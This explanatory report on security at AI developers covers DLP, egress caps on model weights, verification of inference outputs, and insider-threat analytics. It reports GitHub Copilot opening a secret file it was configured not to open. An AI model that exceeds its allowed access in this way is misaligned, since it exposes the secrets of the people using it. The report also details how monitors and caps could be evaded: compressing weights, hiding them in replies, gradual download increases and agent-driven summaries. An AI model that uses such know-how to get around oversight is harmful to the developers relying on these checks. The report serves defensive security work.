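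Code is also awkward to fingerprint. A company's repository may contain a lot of free public code, and a fingerprint of the whole repository would match every other project that uses the same code. Removing sequences that appear in public code, as Shapira and colleagues do with ordinary documents, should help. But an engineer can rename a variable everywhere with one command, and lines of code are so short that a few new names can change most of the sequences. Programs that detect cheating in computing courses therefore replace every name with the same placeholder before hashing. Even that usually fails if the thief translates the code into another programming language.

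The check on the person is also weak. If every engineer is allowed to read nearly everything, the directory can't help distinguish a thief from someone fixing a bug in another team's project.

### Code in AI assistants

Many engineers now have an everyday reason to send code outside the company, because AI coding assistants often run on another company's servers. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025) cites Samsung, which banned ChatGPT after confidential code leaked. One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said senior managers at first discouraged outside AI tools for fear of such leaks. An AI developer can remove much of the need for outside tools by offering staff its own models. Staff who still use a competitor's assistant may be sending code to the company that would benefit from it most.

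A ban on AI assistants is hard to enforce when they are this useful, so some companies send the traffic through their own gateway. PayPal's serves more than 12,000 developers. For uses that involve sensitive data, it can block a request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and put the originals back in the answer. Sasidharan and colleagues describe this for personal and payment data. They give no accuracy figures for the detection, and say that the gateway reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out. This approach would be much less useful for secret code, because a programmer who wants help with an algorithm has to show it to the assistant.

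*SafeGPT* (2026) proposes a check to catch reworded secrets. The check searches a prompt for fixed patterns, then for sensitive names such as internal projects, and then compares the prompt's meaning with that of internal documents. In principle, the last step could catch the sentence "It leaves out one layer in three", which the word fingerprint missed. At an AI developer, it could also flag many innocent questions, because much of the ordinary work is about the same subjects as the secrets.

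Assistants can also send files that nobody pasted. *Impossible to hide secret* (Akhond, Al Mamun et al., 2026) analyzes 446 Reddit posts about security and privacy problems with AI coding tools. One developer had set GitHub Copilot not to open a file of passwords and keys, but it opened the file anyway. When the researchers tried to reproduce this, Copilot read the file and attempted to change it after two rounds of debugging a database connection. People post on Reddit when something goes wrong, so the study can't show how common this is. Because the assistant's own settings can fail, a company should keep secret files off machines where an assistant runs, or use the operating system to control what the assistant can open.

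### OpenAI's shared repository

OpenAI's shared repository is the best-documented example of broad access to code at an AI developer. Reuters described it in the November 2026 article that NDTV carried. The five people who spoke to Reuters said some staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board.

AI agents can now search the repository, so an insider could ask one to find the changes that made the latest model cheaper to train and explain them in a page of plain English. The page might not repeat any phrase from the original files, and it would be far too small to stand out in network traffic. The company would have the best chance of noticing when the agent read the files, if the company's logs recorded that the agent was working for the insider.

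OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories, and that the shared one doesn't hold the weights or other critical details of its models. If so, the most damaging theft would be considerably harder than the five people's account suggests. Separate repositories also make DLP easier, because the software can treat everything from a restricted repository as sensitive without analyzing its content. But "much of" doesn't specify how much sensitive work is still in the shared repository, and OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly which DLP rules cover it.

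Outsiders have also reached the shared repository. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the repository. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, independent researchers found other flaws that would have exposed internal code, and said OpenAI disregarded their reports at first. OpenAI said it had acted on them immediately. An intruder using an employee's account passes the same identity check as the employee, so giving staff broad access also gives it to anyone who steals one of their accounts.

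One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. On November 3, the company published a post announcing further internal security work and higher rewards for people who report flaws. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduced the post.

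## Limiting the outbound flow of model weights

A company can use the size of model weights to protect them, even though DLP software can't recognize them by their content. A stolen model would be far larger than almost anything else that leaves the servers holding it, so an egress control on those servers can count outgoing data and slow it down or cut it off without identifying what it contains. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, a US nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, draws a similar distinction for the links between AI computers. A limit uses only the amount and rate of traffic, whereas a network tap typically collects the content. Counting also works on encrypted traffic, which network DLP often can't read.

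### How long a theft would take

The shortest possible time for a theft over the network is:

time = size / permitted rate

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares this model, a copy compressed to a quarter of the size, and a collection of source code, showing how long each would take to send at three different caps.

| Permitted rate | 1 TB model | Compressed copy, 250 GB | Source code, 400 MB |
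|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 6 hours | 32 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 2.3 days | 5 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 53 minutes |

Stealing a one-terabyte model takes about a day at 100 megabits per second and about three months at 1 megabit per second. In three months, the company may have released a better model.

A slow theft also gives the security team more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this as a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 5 percent, a thief who needs 93 days has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, but one who cuts the time to 23 days by compressing the weights has a chance of about 31 percent.

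A thief may also be able to compress the weights more than fourfold. Brown and colleagues report that 16-bit weights could shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, cutting a theft from months to days, though they tested this mainly on small models. For weights already stored at one byte each, the factor would be half as large, which would cut the 93 days to between 2 and 12. A company should probably base its cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

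### How low a cap can go

A company can lower the cap on outbound data only so far, because the model's legitimate output leaves by the same route. RAND notes that customers usually need constant online access to these models, which limits how far a company can isolate them.

A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. If customers receive ten billion tokens a day from the model, at about four bytes each, the replies total 40 GB a day, or an average of 3.7 megabits per second. The 1-megabit cap in the table would hold back nearly three quarters of them. The lowest cap that lets every reply through would also let out 1 TB in 25 days.

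A thief would more realistically use only the part of the daily allowance that customers leave unused. Stealing the weights in 25 days would take the whole allowance, and customers would complain within minutes of losing service. If the company allows 50 GB a day and customers use 40 GB, the thief can take 10 GB a day and needs 100 days. A tighter cap leaves less for the thief, but it also makes it more likely that a busy day will cut off paying customers.

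Traffic also rises and falls during the day. If the busiest hour needs three times the average, the company has to permit about 11 megabits per second, and a thief sending at that rate around the clock could steal the weights in 8 days. A separate limit of 50 GB per day raises this to 20 days without slowing anyone down at the busiest hour.

The largest services probably send much more than 40 GB. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post about research on this problem, estimates that OpenAI's daily text output and a leading model are each about 1 TB, so a cap alone would protect the model for about a day. A commenter estimated 1 to 10 TB per data center per day, with models in the same range, and the author largely agreed. These are outsiders' guesses, and the first covers all of OpenAI's models. A company can also split the traffic among several data centers and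 give each a lower cap, which helps if the thief controls only one of them.

The other option is to send less data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, proposes placing one data center inside another. The inner one holds the valuable model and writes the replies. The outer one deals with customers and holds a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. Both can compute the weaker model's predictions at each point in a reply, so the inner one only has to send enough information to correct them, and easily predicted words take almost no data to send. Greenblatt thought it plausible that this could shrink text a hundredfold, but said he was extremely uncertain.

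*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured compression on real chatbot conversations. Predictions from a general language model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size, and versions of the model adapted to particular subjects reduced it to 9 percent. With that much compression, according to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, stealing the weights would take 5 to 10 days instead of one. *Haiku to Opus* also tested having a small model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits had to be sent out. If that worked every time, it could stretch the theft to about 250 days, but on harder problems it fixed only 7 to 38 percent of the small model's mistakes. The paper suggests giving the most capable models the strictest limits and letting a weaker model write out the full answers.

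A company can also set a lower cap on outbound data if it avoids sending data that nobody outside needs. Redwood Research points out that customers already have their own prompts, that rejected drafts and most of a model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside, and that the company's researchers could do their heaviest work on servers next to the model.

Greenblatt originally hoped that upload limits could prevent anyone from stealing a full model over the network, not just delay the theft. He argued that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights, though he called this ratio the main uncertainty. With enough compression of the output, the company could then set a lifetime upload limit smaller than the model. This now looks difficult for a very popular model, even with hundredfold compression, because at 1 TB a day, a year of output would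 be 365 times the size of a 1 TB model.

### The parts of an egress control

A rate limit is only one part of the system. An engineer who maintains the servers that run the model might decide to send the weights to online storage she has rented.

The servers are in an enclave, an isolated part of the network whose only connection to the outside is a gateway. An employee can log in from her laptop and give commands, but everything the servers send back goes through the gateway and counts toward the total outbound data.

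Under default-deny networking, the company's gateway refuses every connection to a destination that the company hasn't approved. If an employee tries to send model weights to storage she has rented, the gateway blocks the connection and triggers an alert. Ferra.ru's second-hand account attributed this approach to OpenAI in July 2025. A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker, because she would need to find only one address that wasn't on it. Approvals also have to be narrow. If the company approves a large cloud provider as a whole, she can open her own account there and send the weights to it.

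An insider could try to send the weights out through a route that the company has approved, where a limit on the rate of outbound data applies. The company has to apply this limit to the whole enclave that holds the weights, because limits on individual servers give little protection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a 1 TB model, each part is 100 MB, and at 1 megabit per second per server the theft would take less than 14 minutes.

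Alarms on cumulative volume are meant to catch slower thefts. An extra 10 GB of outbound traffic on one day looks like ordinary heavy use, but the same excess every day for a month adds up to 300 GB, which an alarm would detect if it compared monthly totals with the amount of text customers received. RAND's automated checks for long connections and jumps in traffic would probably miss such a theft if an engineer split it into short, steady transfers.

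The last part is controlling removable media, since the other measures don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. The company can disable the ports on servers, keep personal devices out of the data center and destroy failed disks on site.

The company's own transfers of weights may be the hardest traffic for these controls to handle. A newly trained model has to be moved from the servers that trained it to the ones that serve customers, and this transfer looks just like a theft of the whole model. The company has to make an exception for it, ideally one that is limited to a single destination and a few hours and requires a second person's approval. Redwood Research suggests physically carrying the weights between sites so that the gateway never needs such an exception.

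The same post describes a much stricter version. The data center would have one entrance and thick walls, staff would work in groups of five who watch each other, and guards would search them on the way out. Several independent meters, ideally from different manufacturers, would count the outgoing data, and the cable itself would be too slow to carry the model out quickly even if every meter failed. In 2024 Greenblatt, who said he wasn't a security expert, gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

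### What the developers have disclosed

The clearest public account is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It describes "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the computing environments that hold the weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic considered most of its other new controls standard practice at security-conscious companies, but called the bandwidth controls more experimental.

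The limits were not yet low enough to make theft very difficult, but Anthropic expected to reach that point over time, even against an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its systems. It didn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't put it into the formula. It also said it was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls in general, which matters because one unlimited route makes the limits on all the others nearly useless.

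Anthropic reported a benefit that doesn't depend on how low the limit is. Its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why before they could limit it, and this improved the company's ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and that the bandwidth controls were a step toward this.

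The controls work alongside a rule that employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. This access is temporary and expires automatically. But the security standard that includes these measures does not cover insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Outside partners that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls. The listed examples, which aren't meant to be complete, include audit logs and access approval but not bandwidth limits.

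Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has an appendix on model weight security. The reader whose comment on the compression post estimated traffic quoted it as describing "multi-terabyte model weights". If the weights are 3 TB, all the times in the table's second column triple. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing model theft among the areas where the company needs to improve quickly and dramatically.

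Less is public about OpenAI. The 2025 account gives no limit on the amount of data that can go to approved destinations. The company said that its shared repository doesn't hold the weights, without saying how it limits traffic from the servers that do.

### Checking the model's replies

A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the text sent to customers, and the gateway would treat them as legitimate traffic. Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting this by running the model again on another computer.

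A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random using a number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second run should pick the same tokens. A reply that differs may contain something other than the model's own choices. The check works as follows:

1. The company logs each prompt, reply and seed in a record that nobody can alter.
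2. An isolated server picks a random sample of the replies and keeps its choice secret.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each one and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. It scores the differences, and the security team looks into any that are too large for rounding errors to explain.

Honest replies also contain some differences, because computers add long lists of numbers in varying orders, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues, only about 2 percent of positions were uncertain in this way.

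Checking replies takes a moderate amount of extra computing. The second server processes a finished reply all at once, roughly three to five times as fast as the first server wrote it token by token, and it doesn't have to check every reply. If our example service sends 20 million replies a day and 1 percent of them contain stolen data, checking one reply in 200 would catch about 1,000 of them a day.

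The researchers tested the method on open models with up to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it cut the information a thief could get out without being flagged to less than 0.5 percent, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. The theft in our earlier example would take more than 13 years instead of 25 days.

The paper gives the false-positive rate as less than 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another. In our example, checking one reply in 200 would cover 50 million tokens a day, which could mean up to 500,000 false flags at the first rate and about 5,000 at the second. Either would be too many for people to review one by one. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the flags into alarms.

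Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show why that decision matters. They tested a rule that raises an alarm as soon as one token falls into the earlier method's most dangerous class. On four models, it flagged at least 98 percent of the honest streams of 250 replies and never detected the simpler of their two simulated attacks.

The paper's method combines weak evidence from many replies. In a simplified version, suppose 10 percent of honest replies contain a suspicious difference. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5.5 after each suspicious reply and halves it after each ordinary one. Out of ten honest replies, on average, one multiplies the score by 5.5 and nine multiply it by 0.5, so the average multiplier is (5.5 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 1. Honest traffic therefore doesn't raise the score on average. If a theft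 makes half the replies suspicious, each pair of replies multiplies the score by about 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, and the score passes 200 after about eleven replies.

The alarm goes off at a score of 200 to limit false alarms. Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average, so it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that threshold, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for error in their estimate of how often honest replies look suspicious, which brings the total chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 percent. This guarantee is much more useful to a security team than a low error rate per token. It holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used for the estimate, so the company may have to measure again after an update.

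In the tests, the method raised no false alarms and caught the simpler attack every time, typically after 6 to 14 replies. It did much worse against a thief who knew the seed. Across twelve combinations of model and leak rate, it caught this theft every time in three, some of the time in three and never in six. The tests ended after 250 replies, and longer monitoring might have caught more.

The thefts it missed were extremely slow, leaking at most about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief who controlled all ten billion daily tokens in our example could take 38 MB a day. Stealing the 1 TB model would take about 72 years, but stealing the 400 MB of source code would take less than 11 days.

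An Anthropic employee is a co-author of both papers, but the experiments used open models much smaller than the ones these companies sell. The method also depends on some strong assumptions. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief can't tamper with the logs or the second server, can't predict which replies that server will check, and has no other way to get the weights out of the data center.

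### What a cap doesn't protect

The main weakness of rate limits is that they do little to protect secrets much smaller than model weights (see the last column of the first table). A cap that stretches the theft of a model's weights to three months lets a large collection of source code out in under an hour and a password in a fraction of a second. A company therefore has to keep such secrets out of the enclave where it can, and protect them by recognizing their content or restricting who can read them.

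A cap also doesn't stop people from using the model where it is. Redwood Research notes that an attacker could take over the servers and run the model for his own purposes, which it considers less harmful than stealing the weights but still serious. A milder case came to light in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted the company. Nobody took any weights, and the contractors didn't need them to query the model over an ordinary connection.

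Physical theft bypasses the gateway. An insider who can plug a portable drive into the right server can copy a terabyte in hours at most, instead of waiting 93 days. Brown and colleagues leave such insiders out of their analysis, and Greenblatt's odds were about making theft impossible for anyone who doesn't get past the data center's physical security. The people most likely to manage it are those with a reason to be in the building, such as technicians who replace disks.

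The administrators who run the limiter may also be able to bypass it. One who can raise the cap to 10 gigabits per second for 15 minutes could send out the whole terabyte in that time, and one who can add a destination to the approved list could choose where it goes. Requiring a second person to approve such changes makes this harder, as long as the administrator can't change that requirement alone.

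## Scoring unusual behavior

Companies use behavioral analytics software to detect when an insider does things she has never done before, even if she stays under every bandwidth cap and breaks no DLP rule. The software turns each person's logs into daily numbers, compares them with a baseline (a record of normal activity), and combines the differences into a risk score. It then ranks people or events for an analyst to review.

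### From logs to a z-score

Engineers call these numbers features, and most of them count something. In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues counted 408 kinds of activity, such as certain file copies from removable media between noon and 6 p.m. They added six facts about the person, including role, team and supervisor, so each employee's day became a list of 414 numbers. Later steps can't use anything the features leave out. If the features record the number of megabytes but not which files were involved, 300 MB of public code looks the same as 300 MB of secret code.

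Take the engineer who copied 300 MB of training code on a Thursday evening before leaving for a rival. Suppose that over the previous ten working days she downloaded 110, 230, 200, 290, 170, 200, 110, 230, 290 and 170 MB. The mean is 200 and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the mean, is 60. On Thursday she downloaded her usual 200 MB as well as the code, for a total of 500. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between that day and the mean:

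z = (500 − 200) / 60 = 5

If daily downloads followed a bell curve, a score of 5 or higher would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million days. Extreme days are far more common in real download data, so a score of 5 is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it would be under a bell curve.

Her downloads can also be compared with her team's. If they were all fetching code for a launch that week, her colleagues might have downloaded 600 MB on average on Thursday, with a standard deviation of 100 MB. Her 500 MB would then score (500 − 600) / 100 = −1, which is slightly low for the team.

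An employee's activity can also be normal by his own history but unusual for his team. Suppose an engineer on another team has downloaded about 1,100 MB every day for a year, while his teammates average 600 MB with a standard deviation of 100 MB. He scores about 0 against his own history and 5 against his team. He may maintain the team's test data, or he may have been stealing code all year.

Comparing people with their own past helps find sudden changes, and comparing them with colleagues helps find bad habits. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes a product that does both and also compares each person with the whole organization.

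The score depends heavily on which colleagues someone is compared with. The engineer's 500 MB would look enormous next to a group that included lawyers and recruiters. Microsoft's product picks up to 20 peers for each person based on shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors, and gives small groups more weight. This makes sense because sharing a mailing list with six people reveals more about someone's job than sharing one with six thousand. Another Microsoft product, described in *Create and manage insider risk management policies*, groups people who open the same sites, are close together in the organization chart, or have similar job titles.

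A baseline also has to change as people's work does. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving average, where each new mean is 8 percent of the latest day's value plus 92 percent of the old mean. After Thursday, the engineer's mean would rise to 0.08 × 500 + 0.92 × 200 = 224 MB.

### From signals to a ranked list

The usual way to combine signals is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Here is the engineer's Thursday with invented weights:

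| Signal | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads against her own history | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Downloads above her team's average | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Upload to a cloud service she has never used | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Work at an unusual hour | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

Kausar and colleagues set a different threshold for each person. It starts at 4.24 for ordinary staff and 5.44 for administrators, so a score of 5 would exceed the starting threshold for the engineer but not for an administrator who did the same thing. Administrators' legitimate work looks suspicious more often, but they can also do the most damage. The system also requires at least two kinds of evidence before it confirms an alert, so a large download alone would not be enough. They developed the system mostly on simulated employees.

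They also fixed their weights in advance. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) instead uses records of past breaches to find the weights that best separate malicious from innocent behavior. Few companies have caught enough insiders to do this well.

Analysts can review only a few cases a day, so the ranking often matters more than the threshold. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018. In the main test, the system ranked people every day by their activity over the past week, and analysts looked at the top few. It left out anyone the analysts had reviewed in the previous seven days, because a person who ranks high on Monday will probably rank high on Tuesday for the same reasons.

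Facade groups similar actions and counts only the highest score in each group, because adding up the scores of everything a person did would rank the busiest people highest. If someone opens three similar documents that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and a database table that scores 0.6, the total is 1.5 instead of 3.1. Facade also drops a high-scoring event if several people with similar coworkers did much the same thing, on the theory that they probably had a shared business reason.

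A ranking always has somebody at the top, even on a day when nobody did anything wrong.

### Other ways to measure unusualness

Fixed rules need no baseline. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives examples such as alerting when someone who isn't on call gets into production systems outside working hours, or when access is refused five times in ten minutes. Rules are easy to explain to the person they flag. Kantchelian and colleagues consider well-tuned rules excellent against known behavior, but nearly impossible to write in sufficient numbers as systems and attackers change.

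Statistical thresholds, such as an alert at a z-score of 4, catch changes that no existing rule covers. The simplest version checks only whether something is new, such as the first time a person uses a device or opens a dataset. Both methods usually evaluate one feature at a time.

An isolation forest uses many features together. The software picks a feature at random, splits the days at a random value, and keeps splitting until every day is alone. Over many repetitions, unusual days tend to end up alone after fewer splits. *RIFT* (2026) works out the case with one feature, where the chance that a split lands in a gap is the gap's width divided by the whole range. The engineer's eleven days run from 110 to 500 MB, with nothing between 290 and 500. The first split has a 210 / 390, or 54 percent, chance of separating Thursday from all the others, while a day in the middle would take at least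 two splits to isolate.

The score, as given in *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), a paper about a particle accelerator, is:

score = 2^(−h / c)

Here h is the average number of splits it took to isolate the day, and c is the typical number for that amount of data, about 10.2 for 256 days. A day that takes 3 splits scores 0.82, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5. Scores near 1 suggest an anomaly, and scores of about 0.5 or less are normal. The method can pick out a day with fairly large downloads at a fairly odd hour from a rarely used laptop, even if none of these would stand out alone.

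An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each day's features into a shorter summary and then tries to rebuild them. It learns from mostly normal days, so it rebuilds those well, and the size of its error on a new day is the anomaly score. Suppose engineers who download a lot usually also submit a lot of code changes, but one day an engineer's downloads are 5 standard deviations above average while her code changes are exactly average. A network trained on the usual pattern might rebuild both values as 2.5, giving a score of (5 − 2.5)² + (0 − 2.5)² = 12.5. If both had been at 5, the score would have been about zero. Tuor and colleagues break such scores down by feature so that an analyst can see which activity caused the alert.

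Sequence models account for the order of events. In one version by Tuor and colleagues, a network uses a person's previous days to predict the next, and the score is −ln(probability of what the person actually did). A day to which the model gave a 1 in 10 chance scores 2.3, and a 1 in 10,000 day scores 9.2. Order can also matter within a single theft, because steps that are common individually are much less common in sequence. Microsoft's insider-risk product looks for a download followed by steps such as renaming the file, sending it out and deleting it.

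Some methods use a graph of which people open which files. Facade uses the same kind of information, though it isn't strictly a graph algorithm. It describes a file by the people who have opened it, not by its contents. It describes an employee by the people she meets, reviews code with, or shares a manager or cost center with. Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine distance between the two lists, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they have nothing in common.

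Suppose each list had only two numbers, and a speech researcher's list was (0.96, 0.28). A document that the speech team uses, with the list (1, 0), would score 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A chip-design document with the list (0, 1) would score 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. Opening the chip-design document once would be enough to produce that high score, whereas a method that counts megabytes would detect her only if she took a lot of data.

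Google had too few real thefts to learn from, so the engineers made artificial ones by pairing one employee's file access with a different employee's description. Kantchelian and colleagues show that a model trained this way should rank events by a ratio called lift:

lift = P(action and person's context) / (P(action) × P(person's context))

If chip documents make up 1 in 100 of all accesses but only 1 in 10,000 of those by speech researchers, the lift is the ratio of the second rate to the first, 0.01, and a speech researcher opening one is suspicious. A file that hardly anyone opens can still have a high lift for the small team that owns it. People with unusual jobs therefore don't score as suspicious just because their work is unusual, at least if the model has learned the ratio accurately.

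### Resignations, transfers and access requests

A download can be more suspicious if the engineer resigned the day before. Software can use this information to decide whom to score. Microsoft offers a policy on theft by departing staff that starts scoring someone when the personnel system sends a resignation or termination date, or when the company deletes the person's account. Other systems score everyone but increase the sensitivity for some people. Texas A&M University's *Insider Risk Management* describes increasing it for people who are leaving, and says the software can also take in performance improvement plans.

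Ideally, the weight would reflect how much more often leavers steal. If 5 percent of staff are working out their notice and they commit 40 percent of thefts, they steal at eight times the average rate. But a company only knows about the thefts it found. If investigators have always searched leavers' laptops and rarely anyone else's, they will have found thefts mostly among leavers, and the weight will be too high.

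When an employee changes teams, her own history becomes misleading because nearly everything she opens in the new job is new to her. Facade updates its description of each employee daily, so her new files soon look normal given who her new colleagues are. The company might also want it to look suspicious if she opens her old team's files, but this could take a while if she still meets with those colleagues and reviews their code.

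An approved access request is a good explanation for opening a restricted project, but someone planning a theft has to request access too. Kausar and colleagues multiply their estimate of malicious intent by 0.85 for each approved event that suggests an innocent explanation, so three approvals cut it to 61 percent of its original value. If managers approve nearly every request, an insider can lower her score by requesting access.

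### Bias, including by nationality

A scoring system can treat people differently by nationality without having any record of it, so deleting nationality from the staff directory would not prevent this. One Microsoft query finds failed sign-ins from a country where the person has never connected before and their peers rarely connect. This is a sensible way to look for stolen passwords, but it can also pick out a researcher who mistypes her password while visiting her parents abroad, especially if she is the only one on her team from that country.

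Weights fitted to past cases can also repeat the prejudices of the people who chose those cases. The Investigations and Threat Management Service, an internal security unit at the US Commerce Department, shows how bad such records can be. A report by minority staff on the Senate Commerce Committee described "race-based" investigations by the unit, and whistleblowers said it habitually targeted people of Chinese and Middle Eastern descent, according to Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says*. The department closed the unit in 2021, Axios reported that September. Investigators, not an algorithm, chose these targets, but software trained on their case files would have learned to make similar choices.

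One alert can make later alerts more likely. In the system that Kausar and colleagues describe, each person has a trust score that affects the threshold for the next alert. The score falls by 0.18 after a confirmed alert and rises by 0.05 after a false one. If an analyst wrongly confirms an alert, the employee's score recovers only after four later alerts are marked as false, and until then the system flags her more easily.

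Google tries to limit bias in Facade by describing people only with information that is already public inside the company, and by leaving out private meetings. Kantchelian and colleagues also say they check that certain categories of employees aren't over-represented in the results, but they don't name the categories or give the figures. The check is still worth copying, because features that look unbiased can produce a very biased list of suspects.

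### Why baselines fail

New hires have no history to compare with. Tuor and colleagues found that scores start out large and fall as the model learns normal behavior. Microsoft says its baselines take at least 10 days to build. In the moving average described earlier, the initial guess still makes up 43 percent of the mean after 10 days and about 10 percent after 28. Comparing a new hire with her colleagues solves most of this problem, though she has had few meetings or code reviews to show whom she works with. A person who joins in order to steal is harder to detect, because her own baseline will include the theft from the start. The simulation by Kausar and colleagues doesn't test this case, since its insiders do nothing wrong until the baselines are ready.

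Even established researchers have irregular download patterns. Suppose a researcher downloads 100 MB a day for 19 days and 50 GB on the twentieth, when a training run finishes. His daily mean is about 2.6 GB, with a standard deviation of about 10.9 GB. When the next run finishes, another legitimate 50 GB download scores 4.4, the number of standard deviations above his mean. A theft of 20 GB on an ordinary day would score only 1.6. Taking logarithms of the volumes first would raise the theft's score to 3.7, but the legitimate download would still score higher.

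Comparing an employee with colleagues also works poorly if everyone on the team works on something different. Irregular amounts of activity are less of a problem for Facade because it looks at which files someone opens, but it can't detect a researcher who steals the files she works on every day. Kantchelian and colleagues call this its main limitation. At an AI developer, those everyday files may be the ones a rival would pay for. Facade also ignores anything that more than 2,000 people open in a day, so it could fail to score a company-wide code repository if the logs recorded the repository as a single item.

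A slow increase can go undetected because the baseline adapts to it. Suppose the engineer downloads 5 MB more each working day than the day before. The moving average settles 62.5 MB below her daily total, so with a standard deviation of 60 MB her z-score stays at about 1, apart from ordinary variation. After 100 days she is downloading 700 MB a day and has taken about 25 GB more than she normally would have.

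Microsoft tries to catch gradual increases by adding up a person's outgoing transfers and comparing the total with the norm for other people in the organization over the past 30 days. A company could also compare the total with a saved baseline from last year. Neither method helps much if the whole team's work has grown at the same rate.

Facade has a similar weakness. A person's first visit to a file still scores high, but repeated visits make that person part of the file's normal history. The researchers also added records of simulated attacks to the training data as if they were normal. With up to four copies of each record, the system still found some of the attacks when analysts reviewed only 1 in 100,000 events, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance.

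AI agents can make a baseline useless within a week. Suppose an engineer normally opens 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and then starts using coding agents that open 3,000 a day under her account. Her z-score jumps to 296, and colleagues who make the same switch have similar jumps. The company can't investigate all of them, so it lets the baselines adjust. Her new mean is 3,000, with a standard deviation of perhaps 1,000. Stealing 400 extra files would now raise her z-score by only 0.4, compared with 40 under the old baseline.

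Giving agents their own identities would keep their activity out of her baseline, but the company would then need baselines for the agents. Facade can't provide these in its current form because agents have no meetings, managers or code-review partners, and Kantchelian and colleagues consider how to describe agents an open question. For automated jobs in general, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* uses signs such as a new outgoing destination or a program that has never run before. These signs should work for a job that does the same thing every night, but a coding agent may run new programs every hour because somebody asked it to.

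## Detection rates, false alarms and the checking of alerts

Even when behavioral analytics software ranks people sensibly, most of its alerts can be false, because theft is rare. Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff who each work 250 days a year, and on 50 of those 1.25 million person-days somebody steals data or prepares to. If the software flags 90 percent of the malicious days (its detection rate) and 0.1 percent of the innocent ones (its false-positive rate), more than 96 percent of its alerts would be false.

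### From detection rate to precision

Precision is the share of alerts that point to real malicious activity. It depends on the two rates above and on the base rate, which is how common malicious activity is among everything monitored. Bayes' rule combines them:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The top line is the share of all person-days that are both malicious and flagged. The bottom line adds the days that are innocent and flagged, so it covers every alert. The base rate here is 50 / 1,250,000 = 0.00004, which gives:

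precision = 0.000036 / (0.000036 + 0.001) = 0.035, or 3.5 percent

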